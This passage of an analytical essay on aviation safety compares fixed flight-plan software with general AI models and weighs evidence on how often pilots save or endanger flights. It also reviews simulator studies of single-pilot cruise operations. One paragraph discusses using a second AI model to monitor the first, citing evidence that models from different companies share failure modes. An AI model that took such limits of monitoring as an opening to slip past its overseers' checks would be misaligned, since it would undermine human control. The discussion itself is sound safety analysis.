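The error behind the Swanwick failure is obvious in hindsight, because a flight from Los Angeles to Paris does not leave British airspace in North Dakota. A programmer has to write a rule for such a case in advance, whereas a general model can use what it has learned about geography, aircraft and computers to handle a case that nobody listed. Such a model could probably have identified the right DVL from the flight plan and a map. With the records from both systems, it might also have noticed that the same message kept coming back, and saved the engineers several hours.

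That would be resilience in Woods's sense. Raw ability is no longer much of an obstacle. Kelly and colleagues list recent AI achievements that are much harder than reading a flight plan, including a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

The case against relying on general models is that they could fail more often than conventional programs, and in ways that are harder to notice. NATS's program stopped once in more than 15 million plans. At 800 plans an hour, a general model that read 99.9% of them correctly would make a mistake every 75 minutes on average. When NATS's program reached an impossible result, it shut down and set off an alarm. A general model could instead pass on a plausible but wrong route, and the controller might not notice until the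 aircraft turned the wrong way.

Fixed rules also fail in a repeatable way. The program stopped every time it received the Los Angeles plan, so engineers could study the failure, identify the six conditions and install a permanent correction about three weeks later. A general model may answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, which makes the cause much harder to find. Retraining it to correct one mistake can change its answers to other questions, so engineers would have to retest those.

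This difference is easy to exaggerate. Nobody predicted the failures of 2008 or 2023, although every step followed fixed rules. The rules made the failures easier to explain afterwards, but complicated software with old parts and lost documentation can be hard to predict whether or not it learns.

A sensible compromise would be to let the fixed program handle ordinary flight plans and pass only the few it rejects to a general model, whose answers a person could then check. That would have suited the Swanwick failure well, as would the simple check that the supplier dropped in 2021. It would not have helped on Qantas 72, because the computers accepted the false reading and so would not have referred it to a model or a person.

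Another idea is to have a second model, from a different company, check the first. That works only if the two make different mistakes. *CogGym* (2026), a project that compares AI models with people on published psychology experiments, gives some reason to doubt that they would. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well and badly on the same experiments. The researchers attribute this mainly to shared limitations, including a tendency to be more confident than people are, and doubt that switching to another family of models would help much by itself. The experiments measure how closely a model's judgements match people's, not whether they are right, and neither model is the newest of its kind. Still, an airline that wanted one model to fly and another to monitor would have to show that their errors were different, rather than assume so because the models came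 from different companies.

### Measurements that could settle the question

The most useful experiment would test a runway system on airports and types of weather excluded from its training data. Engineers would report its error rates in familiar and unfamiliar conditions separately, and test a general model and pilots on the same images. If the specialised system's error rate rose from 1% to 20% in unfamiliar conditions and the general model's only from 1% to 2%, that would be strong evidence that broad training reduces brittleness. If both rates rose sharply, the general model's broad training would be of little use for this task.

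The engineers would also need to separate what a system can do from how reliably it does it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) proposes a way to do this for language models. The researchers typically asked a model each question in seven to ten wordings, using six sets of questions on facts, mathematics and the use of software tools. Besides the usual accuracy score, they estimated the share of questions that a model could answer correctly in at least some wordings.

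Both numbers matter because two models that each score 80% can fail in different ways. One might answer 80 questions out of 100 correctly in every wording and always get the other 20 wrong. Another might answer all 100 correctly, but only in eight wordings out of ten. If the 20 hard questions share a recognisable feature, such as fog, designers can avoid using the first model in those conditions. The second model's errors have no such feature to avoid, although asking it each question several times and taking the most common answer may remove many of them. For a camera, the equivalent of rewording a question would be showing it the same runway from slightly different angles, in different light or through a dirty lens.

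A third measurement is how often and how early the system warns of a mistake before making it. A system that is wrong once in 1,000 approaches but almost always gives a warning 30 seconds earlier may be safer than one that is wrong half as often and never gives a warning. The test must also count false alarms, because a system could warn of every error by raising the alarm on every approach.

Anyone who proposes a backup should measure how often it fails together with the main system. If each is wrong in 3% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 9 cases out of 10,000. If they always fail on the same cases, both will be wrong in 300 out of 10,000, and the backup adds nothing. Finding where a real pair falls between these figures requires testing both systems on the same difficult cases.

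Showing that a system rarely fails takes a great deal of data. To show with 95% confidence that a new flight-plan system fails less than once in 15 million plans, NATS would have to run about 45 million plans through it without a failure, which is roughly 15 years of traffic at the old system's rate. A simulator could produce that many plans much sooner, but only with the kinds of trouble its programmers had thought of. Engineers would have to add strange cases from real operations, such as a plan with two waypoints called DVL.

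## How often pilots save flights and how often they endanger them

NATS knew how many flight plans its program had handled, so it could compare one failure with more than 15 million successes. Nobody has a comparable count of the problems pilots have handled. Investigators examine accidents in great detail, but people have little reason to report a problem that a crew spots early and deals with. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a body of regulators, researchers and industry experts, found in 2013 that very few sources of safety data record pilots overcoming trouble. Most of the arguments about whether pilots make flying safer are attempts to make up for this missing data.

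### The NASA calculation

In a 2019 thought experiment, Holbrook compared the number of accidents involving human error with the number of flights on which pilots managed malfunctions. Airliners had 388 accidents between 2007 and 2016. If human error played a part in 80% of them, it contributed to about 310. For malfunctions, Holbrook used the working group's figure that pilots manage them on 20% of normal flights. Twenty per cent of the decade's 244 million departures is about 48.8 million flights, or 157,000 for each accident involving human error.

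Holbrook wanted to show that safety analysts who study only accidents miss much of pilots' work, and the numbers show this. A NASA team later made a stronger claim in the magazine of the pilots' union, ALPA. According to *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), pilots "intervened to keep flights safe" more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed.

But managing a malfunction is not the same as preventing an accident. A burst engine is a malfunction, and so is a broken cabin-temperature sensor. What matters is how many of the 48.8 million flights would have ended in an accident if no pilot had been there. Pilots come out even if they prevented 310 accidents, which is one for every 157,000 malfunctions they managed (48.8 million divided by 310). A few other rates show how much depends on this number:

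| Malfunctions that would have caused an accident without pilots | Accidents prevented in ten years | Accidents involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 310 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 310 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 | 310 |

The accident record fits all three rows equally well, because every flight in it had pilots and nobody flew the same flights without them. There is also no single true rate at which pilots save flights, because the rate depends on what would replace them. An aircraft that can shut down a burning engine and divert by itself needs rescuing less often than today's airliners do.

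The figure of 310 is also less reliable than it looks, because it uses an 80% share from a work published in 2001 rather than a review of the reports on these 388 accidents. A pilotless aircraft would not always have avoided an accident "involving" human error. On Air France 447, for example, the pilots reacted badly to a fault that the automation had already left them to handle.

### What the observers counted

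The working group's 20% figure comes from observations of 9,155 airline flights worldwide. Trained observers sat in the cockpit on ordinary flights and noted "threats", meaning anything that could complicate the flight and might reduce its safety margin. On 20% of flights, they noted an aircraft malfunction, which the group defines as equipment that does not work or works improperly.

So the 20% figure counts flights on which something was broken. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) later made it sound much more serious in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, where they describe the same 20% as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention".

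Many of these problems probably arose on the ground. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports that, in an archive of similar observations, 73% of the threats from airlines' own operations arose before take-off. This class includes malfunctions, late paperwork and loading problems. If malfunctions follow the same pattern, crews met most of them at the gate or while taxiing, when they could still call an engineer or refuse to leave. Refusing to leave may well prevent an accident, but it doesn't require a pilot in the air.

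The British pilots' union, BALPA, objects that 20% is too low. Its paper *Understanding what goes well to deliver flight safety* points out that the figure covers only malfunctions, so pilots must intervene successfully far more often. BALPA is right, since the observers recorded bad weather on almost 60% of flights, and only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered in the flight management computer. But counting more interventions doesn't show that pilots prevented more accidents. If they intervened on 60% of flights, they would need to prevent one accident in every 470,000 interventions to offset the accidents they cause, and the true rate would still be unknown.

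### Fourteen crews who did better than expected

Another approach is to study flights that crews clearly saved, as Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) did for the FAA in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*. They chose 14 airline accidents that ended better than anyone might have expected, drawing mainly on an FAA database of lessons from accidents and on ALPA's awards for airmanship. They identified what the crews had done beyond flying competently and following checklists.

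Crews often adapted a procedure that didn't quite fit the situation. In 2017, an engine came apart on an Air France A380 over Greenland. The flight management computer calculated an altitude at which the other three engines could maintain the aircraft's speed, but the calculation left out the extra drag from the damaged engine. The aircraft kept slowing down, so the captain descended in steps until the speed held, more than 5,000 feet below the calculated altitude. This was a minor case of brittle automation, which the captain could correct by watching the speed.

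Other crews have faced emergencies for which they had no procedure. In 1988, heavy rain and hail stopped both engines of a TACA Boeing 737 descending towards New Orleans. The pilots had no checklist for losing both engines, so they adapted the one for losing a single engine, but they could not get usable power. They planned to come down in a canal until, at about 1,500 feet, the first officer noticed a strip of grass on the levee beside it. The captain slid the aircraft sideways to lose speed, which airline pilots didn't do in large jets, and landed on the grass. All 45 people aboard survived.

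The study deliberately leaves out the crews' mistakes, some of which were serious. In 2001, a fuel line to the right engine of Air Transat 236 was leaking. The crew saw that the tanks were out of balance and pumped fuel from the left wing to the right, where it leaked away too. Both engines eventually stopped over the Atlantic, and the crew glided about 75 miles to a runway in the Azores. They flew the glide superbly, but they might not have had to glide so far if they had handled the leak differently. US investigators found that the crew of American 1400 prolonged an engine fire in 2007 by breaking off an emergency checklist for less important tasks.

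### United 232

The clearest rescue in the study is also one of the least complete. On 19 July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 with 296 people aboard was cruising at 37,000 feet from Denver to Chicago when the fan in its tail engine broke apart. That single failure disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. The designers had provided three so that the crew could still control the plane after losing one or two.

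The first officer was turning the controls fully left and pulling them fully back, but the aircraft was descending in a right turn and was close to rolling over. The captain, Alfred Haynes, reduced power on the left engine, and the wings came level.

That let the crew steer. More power on the right engine than on the left turned the aircraft left, and the opposite setting turned it right. Controlling height was harder. The nose would drop, the aircraft would gather speed and climb, and then it would slow down and drop its nose again. To damp these swings, the crew had to add power as the nose went down and reduce it as the nose came up, the reverse of what they would do if they judged by speed alone.

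Denny Fitch, a pilot who trained and checked United's DC-10 crews, was travelling as a passenger and offered to help. Haynes put him in charge of the throttles. By chance, Fitch had already practised controlling an airliner with the throttles alone in a simulator. He had wondered whether it was possible after a Japan Air Lines jumbo lost its hydraulics and crashed in 1985.

The crew asked United's maintenance engineers for ideas, but the engineers had none. Since the aircraft tended to turn right, the pilots worked their way towards Sioux City, Iowa, in right-hand circles. They dumped fuel, lowered the wheels by the emergency method and lined up with a runway. Without hydraulics they couldn't extend the flaps, so they came in at 215 knots, sinking at 1,620 feet a minute. About 100 feet above the ground, the right wing dropped, and the aircraft crashed on the runway. Of the people on board,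 112 died and 184 survived.

Haynes later named luck as the most important factor. Fitch happened to be on board, the day was clear and the land was flat. The emergency services were changing shifts, so twice the usual number of staff were available, and 285 members of the National Guard were on duty nearby.

This is resilience in Woods's sense, because nobody had planned for the failure and the crew improvised, steering with the engines and enlisting someone else on board to help. An automatic system of the time would have had no working controls to move. But a computer can use the same technique once someone has thought of it. In 1995, NASA landed an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, with software that controlled its path by engine thrust alone. Such software would make an aircraft robust to losing its hydraulics, but not to other failures that nobody has planned for.

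### The crews who are not on the list

Holbrook and colleagues retell a story from the Second World War about where to put armour on Allied aircraft. Analysts had plotted the bullet holes on aircraft that came back, and the first idea was to protect the places with the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back, so the armour was needed where the returning aircraft had few holes.

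Holbrook and colleagues use the story to argue that analysts should study successful flights as well as accidents. It is also a reason for caution about the 14 rescues, because Sarter and colleagues chose crews whose improvising had worked. The AirAsia captain who reset two flight computers in the air was also improvising, and that aircraft crashed. Fourteen successes can show that people can do remarkable things, but estimating how often they succeed requires knowing how many other crews tried and failed.

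Only six of the 14 rescues on the list happened between 2007 and 2016. Even if all six aircraft would have crashed without their pilots, that is far fewer than the 310 in the NASA calculation. The researchers never meant the list to be complete, and they left out some events that had no official report. Still, if pilots prevented more accidents than they caused in that decade, most of the prevented accidents must have been much less famous than these, and perhaps nobody outside the cockpit noticed them.

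Sarter and colleagues did make one comparison that includes failures. They set three of the rescues beside two crashes in which the aircraft had also lost power from both engines:

- TACA 110, Air Transat 236 and a Scandinavian Airlines jet that came down in a field in 1991 carried 480 people between them, and all of them survived.
- Tuninter 1153 ran out of fuel in 2005 because mechanics had fitted the wrong type of fuel gauge. It came down in the sea off Sicily, and 16 of the 39 people aboard died.
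- On TransAsia 235, in 2015, a fault shut off the power from one engine just after take-off from Taipei. The pilots misread the problem and shut down the other engine, which was working. The crash killed 43 of the 58 people aboard.

The researchers found that the three successful crews stayed calm and communicated well, both with each other and with controllers. On the Tuninter flight, a pilot began to pray and the controller struggled with English. On the TransAsia flight, the pilots acted without checking with each other. Calm and good communication probably help, but the researchers knew how each flight had ended when they judged its crew, which could have made them more likely to hear panic in the recordings from the crashes. The flights also differed in altitude and type of aircraft, and five flights are very few to compare. TransAsia hardly belongs in the group, because its crew caused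 the second engine failure.

The working group reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents relevant to how crews manage the flight path. Malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents (about four) and more than half of the incidents (at least 11), and the crews in those incidents coped. Errors in handling the aircraft were a factor in over 60% of the accidents. Crews seem better at dealing with broken equipment than at avoiding their own mistakes, but the group warns that its selection doesn't reflect how often such events happen in general.

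### Errors seen from the cockpit's spare seat

The observers who supplied the 20% figure also recorded pilots' mistakes. Airlines promise crews confidentiality because pilots who feared punishment would fly more carefully than usual while being observed. The archive that Merritt and Klinect describe held observations of more than 4,500 flights by 25 airlines at the time. Crews made at least one error on about 80% of those flights, and the average was about three per flight. Most errors were small, such as a missed callout or a checklist item done late.

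Crews missed or did not respond to about 45% of these errors. This figure includes errors that a pilot noticed and decided to leave alone, so it is an upper limit on the share that both pilots missed. About a quarter of all errors made things worse. Six per cent led to another error, and 19% put the aircraft in a state that clearly reduced its safety margin, such as flying at the wrong altitude. At three errors a flight, aircraft entered such a state roughly once every two flights.

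Over 244 million departures, this comes to well over 100 million occasions on which pilots reduced the safety of a flight, compared with 48.8 million flights on which they managed a malfunction. The reasoning in the union's magazine would imply that pilots endanger flights at least twice as often as they save them. That conclusion is no better than the original one, because nearly all the errors have no consequences, just as nearly all the malfunctions probably would have none, and we can infer little about accidents from either total.

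Some of the mistakes are deliberate. In a talk reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, Klinect said that observers had seen at least one intentional departure from the rules on 49% of flights. About a fifth of these departures were linked to further errors. One example was failing to abandon a landing when the rules required it. Airlines usually tell crews to climb away and try again if an approach is "unstable", for instance because the aircraft is too fast or too high close to the ground. In the observations used by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, crews did so on only 3% of unstable approaches. They landed from the rest, and about one in ten of all unstable approaches ended in a landing outside normal limits, such as one too far down the runway.

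A machine could follow that rule every time, but it is less clear whether it should, because 98% of the attempts to climb away also exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. The manoeuvre keeps pilots busy, and they rarely practise it with all engines working.

Breaking a rule can also save a flight. After an engine failure damaged a Southwest 737 in 2018, the captain ignored the flap setting on the checklist because she doubted that she could control the aircraft with it. Sarter and colleagues count this as a contribution to safety, though an observer might reasonably have recorded it as a failure to follow procedure. Deviations are also common on more ordinary flights. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of over 10 million arrivals at US airports, in which only 12.4% kept fully to the published route and heights. Some of the other crews were careless, while others were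 avoiding a thunderstorm or following a controller's instructions, and flight tracks alone can't show which.

### Germanwings 9525

Error rates also leave out the rare pilot who crashes on purpose. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The first officer, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain could not break through the door, which manufacturers had strengthened to keep hijackers out after the September 2001 attacks. About ten minutes later, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. BEA concluded that Lubitz had planned the crash. He had a mental illness and had not told the airline that he was unfit to fly.

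Such crashes are very rare. Wilson (2016) reports that suicide caused less than 0.3% of 2,758 fatal accidents to US civil aircraft over ten years, or eight at most, and that none of these suicides involved an airline flight. However, US airlines have so few fatal accidents of any kind that the absence of suicides among them is weak evidence. Adding this deliberate crash would hardly change a total of 310 accidents, but it would matter much more in a comparison of deaths, because it killed everyone on board and many of the 310 accidents killed nobody.

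With no pilots on board, no pilot could deliberately crash an aircraft from the cockpit, as Lubitz did on the Germanwings flight, but a ground pilot or an intruder could still send the same command over the data link, possibly to several aircraft. Lubitz waited until he was alone, which also supports keeping a second person in the cockpit. Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would routinely leave one pilot alone there.

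The autopilot flew the descent Lubitz had set. A system that prevented the aircraft from flying into a mountain would have saved the passengers, and it could work on an aircraft that still had two pilots. But it would have to be able to overrule the crew, and on Qantas 72, computers with that kind of control acted on false data and injured more than a hundred people.

### Data that would settle it

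Accident statistics accumulate too slowly to show how often pilots save flights or endanger them. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, in a system with one fatal accident in 10 million flights, a safety improvement can take up to six years to show in the figures, and by then thousands of other things have changed. They also found that pilots seldom report their own successes, because pilots regard adapting to trouble as part of the job.

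Flight recorders can help because they don't rely on pilots to report their own successes. Holbrook and colleagues took the records of 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast as they descended through 1,000 feet. They used a program to learn which earlier conditions tended to lead to this, then looked for flights that had seemed likely to be too fast but passed 1,000 feet at a proper speed. On one, the pilot had selected a new speed in time, and on another the pilot had slowed the descent. This is close to measuring a successful intervention directly. But being too fast at 1,000 feet is much less serious than an accident, and some of the flights the program picked out may never have been in trouble. The recorder also shows what a pilot did but not why. In 2024, the NASA team wrote in ALPA's magazine that pilots' part in keeping routine flights safe was still largely unstudied.

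If reviewers sampled malfunctions at random, they would have to examine about 470,000, and find none that would have ended in an accident without pilots, to show with 95% confidence that the rate of such cases is below one in 157,000. Sorting malfunctions by seriousness first would make the sample manageable. If only 1% could threaten the aircraft, that would leave 488,000 in ten years, and pilots would prevent as many accidents as they cause by saving the flight in about one in 1,600 of those. Reviewers could test that with fewer than 5,000 cases, provided the sorting was right.

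For each case, engineers could set a simulator to the state of the aircraft just before the crew acted and let it run with nobody touching the controls, as BEA did for the first minute of Air France 447. They could then repeat the run with the machine proposed to replace the pilots, and again with several crews who don't know what is coming. They would need to simulate the accidents in the same way, because the machine should be credited only with those it would have avoided. They would also need to have it fly many ordinary flights in the simulator, including some with bad weather and late runway changes, to count the accidents it causes when nothing is broken.

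## Whether one pilot with machine and ground support can match two

Researchers have tested reduced crews in simulated emergencies, though on a small scale. The Dutch and German aerospace research centres, NLR and DLR, studied extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) for EASA, in which one pilot sleeps during the cruise. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) summarises the results.

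### What changes when one pilot sleeps

Zon and Roelen went through 25 situations that can arise in cruise, from a routine radio call to a hijacking. For each, they considered what two pilots do now and what would have to replace one of them while that pilot slept. Their analysis was mostly qualitative, and they did not calculate an accident rate for either arrangement.

Suppose the aircraft has a fuel leak. The pilot notices that the tanks are emptying too fast or unevenly, tries to find the leak, follows the procedure and usually has to land as soon as possible. Two pilots can check each other at every step. A lone pilot has to check their own work, and a person who has just misread something may well misread it again. The lone pilot must also wake the other one, and then carry on alone until that pilot is alert and has been told what happened. (Two pilots are no guarantee either, as Air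 Transat 236 showed.)

Cross-checking came up in many of the 25 situations. A computer could do it for some predictable tasks, but for the rest, Zon and Roelen found no technical or procedural substitute for a colleague.

Some of this risk exists already, because a pilot flies alone whenever the other goes to the toilet or takes a controlled rest. But the solo periods in the study were meant to last up to 150 minutes, more than three times as long as a controlled rest. Much more can change in that time, so the pilot who has been asleep needs a longer briefing on waking.

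Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the lone pilot has to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average. A pilot who can't wait must wake the other one, who may still be groggy, and leave the controls for a few minutes. Zon and Roelen count the absent pilot as incapacitated during that time. Airbus has listed a safe toilet break among the aims of its eMCO design, according to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck's *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (2025), but manufacturers have not disclosed how they would provide one.

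A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet leaves even less time, typically 15 to 30 seconds before people can no longer act usefully. The pilot at the controls can put on a mask at once, and the study assumes the aircraft would begin an emergency descent by itself. The sleeping pilot has to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask within the same few seconds, and it is unclear whether anyone could. A relief pilot asleep on a long flight today faces the same danger, but two others are awake in the cockpit.

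### Nine crews in an A350

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) covers nine crews (18 pilots) who each flew two long flights in an A350 simulator in Munich, during which the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone. The solo period could have lasted 150 minutes, but the researchers designed both flights to go wrong early, and every captain returned to the cockpit within about 40 minutes. The captains spent the time in a briefing room or a coffee bar, so none of them had slept. To imitate the grogginess of a pilot who had, the researchers barred them from acting or joining in decisions until 15 minutes after the call to return.

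On the flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, a passenger fell ill off the coast of Portugal. The cabin crew called the cockpit four times. The passenger was dizzy, then unconscious, then better, and finally in urgent need of a hospital. Meanwhile, the weather at Lisbon, the most obvious place to land, worsened until the airport closed.

Four of the nine pilots recalled the captain after the first or second call, and five waited for the last one. Three of those five chose an airport before the captain was back. One of them overlooked the closure and headed for Lisbon. The pilot noticed the mistake while explaining the decision to the captain, and they went to Faro instead, which added only a few minutes.

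So the captain helped, but mainly as someone to explain things to. Niedermeier and Buch compare this to programmers finding faults by describing their code aloud to a rubber duck, and suggest that lone pilots talk through their decisions. In another crew, the returning captain was the first to propose Lisbon, having missed the official notice about the airport. A fairly simple program that compared the chosen airport with current notices could have caught both mistakes. It might not have helped a third crew, who rushed to land at a very close airport without fully considering the medical care there.

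The other flight, from Munich to San Francisco, tested how a lone pilot copes with broken equipment. Ten minutes into the solo period, one hydraulic system overheated and the pilot called the captain back. As the captain sat down, a second hydraulic system began losing fluid, which left the aircraft dependent on its electrical backup. All nine pilots worked through the checklists alone and switched off the correct pumps, which counts in favour of eMCO.

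Most of the pilots found handling the failure hard work. Their median rating for mental demand was 7.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 3.0 while flying alone with the sick passenger, although two pilots rated it 10 and two rated it 0. One pilot switched off the autopilot by accident and noticed only because an alarm sounded. Several said the A350's automation made the failure manageable and that it would have been much harder in an older Airbus, so the result may not carry over to other aircraft.

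Later, three crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, although it still worked. By that calculation, no nearby runway was long enough, and the crews had to consider London, about an hour further away. They may have left out reverse thrust on purpose, to keep a safety margin. If it was a mistake, having both pilots back in the cockpit did not prevent it.

The 15-minute rule worked badly. Five captains broke it on the first flight and six on the second, usually by helping with calculations or decisions. The ratings therefore probably understate the workload of a pilot who really had to manage alone. Pilots called the rule artificial, and three wanted the woken pilot to judge when they were ready. However, Zon and Roelen warn that people who have just woken up tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

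The captain is responsible for the flight but may be asleep when somebody has to decide where to land. One pilot continued towards Iceland until the captain was allowed to take part, although the aircraft was displaying a warning to land as soon as possible and the British airports were getting further away. Another pilot could have turned back at once and made the wrong decision. Junior pilots also said they might hesitate to wake a captain over what could turn out to be nothing.

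### Five crews who slept

The second experiment included real sleep. In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) report that they planned to bring ten crews to an A320 simulator in Braunschweig twice. After ten months of recruiting, they had five crews (ten pilots), and each crew came once. They did not pay the pilots for their time, and reduced crews are a sensitive subject among pilots.

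The crews arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep. At 6:30, each first officer went to sleep in the cockpit seat while the captain flew alone. Only two crews completed the full 150-minute rest period. Their first officers could sleep for up to 130 minutes, because the procedure kept the last 20 for waking up properly, and they slept for 99 minutes on average.

For the other three crews, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later, an engine caught fire. The researchers wanted to see the effect of sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. According to earlier research, it can last up to 35 minutes.

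Crews with a newly woken pilot took 1.0 minute on average to press the fire button, compared with 0.9 minutes for crews who had completed the solo period and whose first officers had been awake for about an hour. The times for using the fire extinguishers were similarly close. But one of the three woken pilots did not feel fit to act, so the captain had to do both jobs. Sleep inertia also affects accuracy more than speed, so timing the crews may have missed much of its effect. The woken pilots whose sleep the researchers could measure had been in light sleep, and a pilot woken from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably do worse.

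The pilots who stayed awake may be a bigger concern. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One suggested that a tired, bored lone pilot might be a greater problem in an emergency than one who had just woken up. However, they had slept badly and could not have the coffee and snacks they would normally use to stay alert. Fischer and colleagues also had no comparison crews flying the same route with both pilots working throughout, so they could not tell how much of the fatigue came from being alone.

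A longer rest period helps the resting pilot but tires the one at the controls. Most of the pilots thought 150 minutes was too long, mainly because the pilot flying alone could not leave to use the toilet. Shorter periods would solve that but leave less time for sleep, especially if the airline allowed for sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking. With the full 35 minutes set aside for waking, a 150-minute period would leave 115 minutes for sleep, and a 90-minute period only 55.

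A NASA study led by Randall Bailey and published in 2017 compared different groups of airline pilots flying a Boeing 737 simulator as a pair, as a reduced crew with one pilot resting, or alone. Each group handled normal flights and equipment failures. Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than pairs and rated their own safety and performance significantly lower, but pilots in all three groups overcame the failures. The simulator reproduced a current cockpit with no extra help for a lone pilot, so the results show the gap that new equipment or ground support would have to close, but not whether either could close it.

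### Noticing that a pilot is unwell

In a normal cockpit, a second pilot can notice if the first falls ill. In a simulation published in 1971, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that their colleague was subtly incapacitated, with a range from 30 seconds to four minutes. Zon and Roelen use that average as the standard an automatic detector should match. This is rather weak evidence for a standard, because it comes from one old experiment and a colleague today might be quicker or slower.

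According to *eMCO Medical Considerations* (2025), no algorithm can yet use physiological monitoring to detect incapacitation reliably in flight. A second pilot can notice sweating, a change of skin colour or an odd decision, and can ask a question and judge the answer. A camera can measure how often and how long a pilot's eyes close, but sunglasses or poor light may prevent this. Heart or brain sensors would provide more information, but pilots are unlikely to accept wearing them. A computer could also look for illogical inputs, but in cruise a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time. Train drivers often have to press a device at intervals to show that they are alert, and a cockpit could have something similar, provided it did not distract the pilot or raise too many false alarms.

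Cabin crew could check on the pilot instead, perhaps every 15 minutes. If the pilot is equally likely to collapse at any moment between checks, the average delay before discovery is seven and a half minutes, five times as long as in the 1971 simulation. A brief visit may also miss a pilot who is confused but can still answer a routine question. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

A delay in cruise is not necessarily disastrous. Dubois, in *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says*, describes an incident that Spanish investigators examined, in which a pilot became incapacitated while alone and the autopilot flew the aircraft for about ten minutes. An autopilot can usually hold a steady course for much longer, but something else could go wrong in the meantime, or the sick pilot could interfere with the controls.

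### How often it happens

Estimates of how often pilots become incapacitated vary widely because some researchers count only sudden collapse, while others include any illness that distracts a pilot from the work. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of US airline pilots that found up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck give the same number per 10 million hours, apparently by mistake.) At 0.45 per million hours, an airline flying half a million hours a year would have one case about every four and a half years.

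Most cases of pilot incapacitation have less dramatic causes than a heart attack. In a worldwide survey of airline pilots in 1991, stomach and bowel trouble accounted for 58% of cases and earache from a blocked ear for 14%. About 42% of cases happened en route, the part of the flight in which eMCO would leave one pilot alone. Pilots thought safety had definitely suffered in 3% of cases and might have suffered in 45%. Stricter medical examinations would not prevent most of these illnesses, because a pilot can pass an examination and get food poisoning a month later.

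Milder impairment is far more common. In the European researchers' own survey, 4,161 of the 6,300 pilots with usable responses provided information on incapacitation. On average, they had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, more than 4,000 times the rate for medical incapacitation. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, so many of these colleagues were probably just very tired. The rate could also be too low, because pilots could report only what they had noticed.

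The difference matters for the design of a detector. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm every 1,000 hours. If it is meant only for medical incapacitation, the resting pilot will wake for more than 2,000 false alarms for each real case, and may start to ignore them. If it can also catch most of the subtle cases, which are much harder to detect, real alarms will outnumber false ones.

In US accident data from the 1980s, 51 pilots became incapacitated on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases led to 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. This is strong evidence that someone or something must be able to take over, but it does not show that only a second pilot can, because those small aircraft had nothing like Garmin's Autoland.

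### What "not demonstrated" means

Zon and Roelen conclude that it "can currently not be demonstrated" that eMCO is as safe as two-pilot flying. The main obstacles concern cross-checking, sleep inertia and detecting incapacitation. EASA adds that this conclusion takes current cockpit design as the reference and holds within the limits of the research.

This is a weaker conclusion than that eMCO is unsafe. To show that, researchers would have needed evidence that lone pilots caused more accidents than pairs, or at least handled the same emergencies worse. One of the nine pilots flying alone made the mistake of choosing Lisbon, but neither European experiment included normal two-pilot crews, so nobody knows how many of them would have done the same. With only nine pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.3% to 48%.

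The researchers also had to assess a system they had not seen. Manufacturers told them that an eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot and help with failures, but did not disclose how. The simulator crews therefore used existing cockpits, with procedures the researchers had written. The manufacturers' design might perform much better, but it might also have faults that nobody outside the companies can look for yet.

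The missing evidence still counts against eMCO, because its proponents must show that it passes the test. Some obstacles are also practical, and better statistics would not remove them. The pilot would still need cover for toilet breaks and a second opinion on where to land.

Even the economic case is uncertain. Zon and Roelen assume that regulators will not extend pilots' working hours for eMCO, so they expect no financial benefit from longer duty periods. If regulators did extend working hours, a flight might depend on both pilots getting their planned sleep. Waking a colleague early could then force the flight to land before reaching its destination, which would give a lone pilot a strong reason to delay asking for help.

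### One pilot from take-off to landing

In eMCO, the backup for a sick pilot is asleep a few metres away. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), there is no other pilot aboard, even near the ground, where a few seconds can matter. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck therefore think the aircraft would have to detect incapacitation almost instantly, then continue or abandon the take-off, choose an airport and land by itself. In practice, it would need to fly autonomously.

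If the machine can fly the whole route, the pilot's main job becomes making decisions when something unforeseen happens. The pilot would spend most flights watching and might then have to make a difficult decision with no warning, which is the arrangement Bainbridge criticised in 1983.

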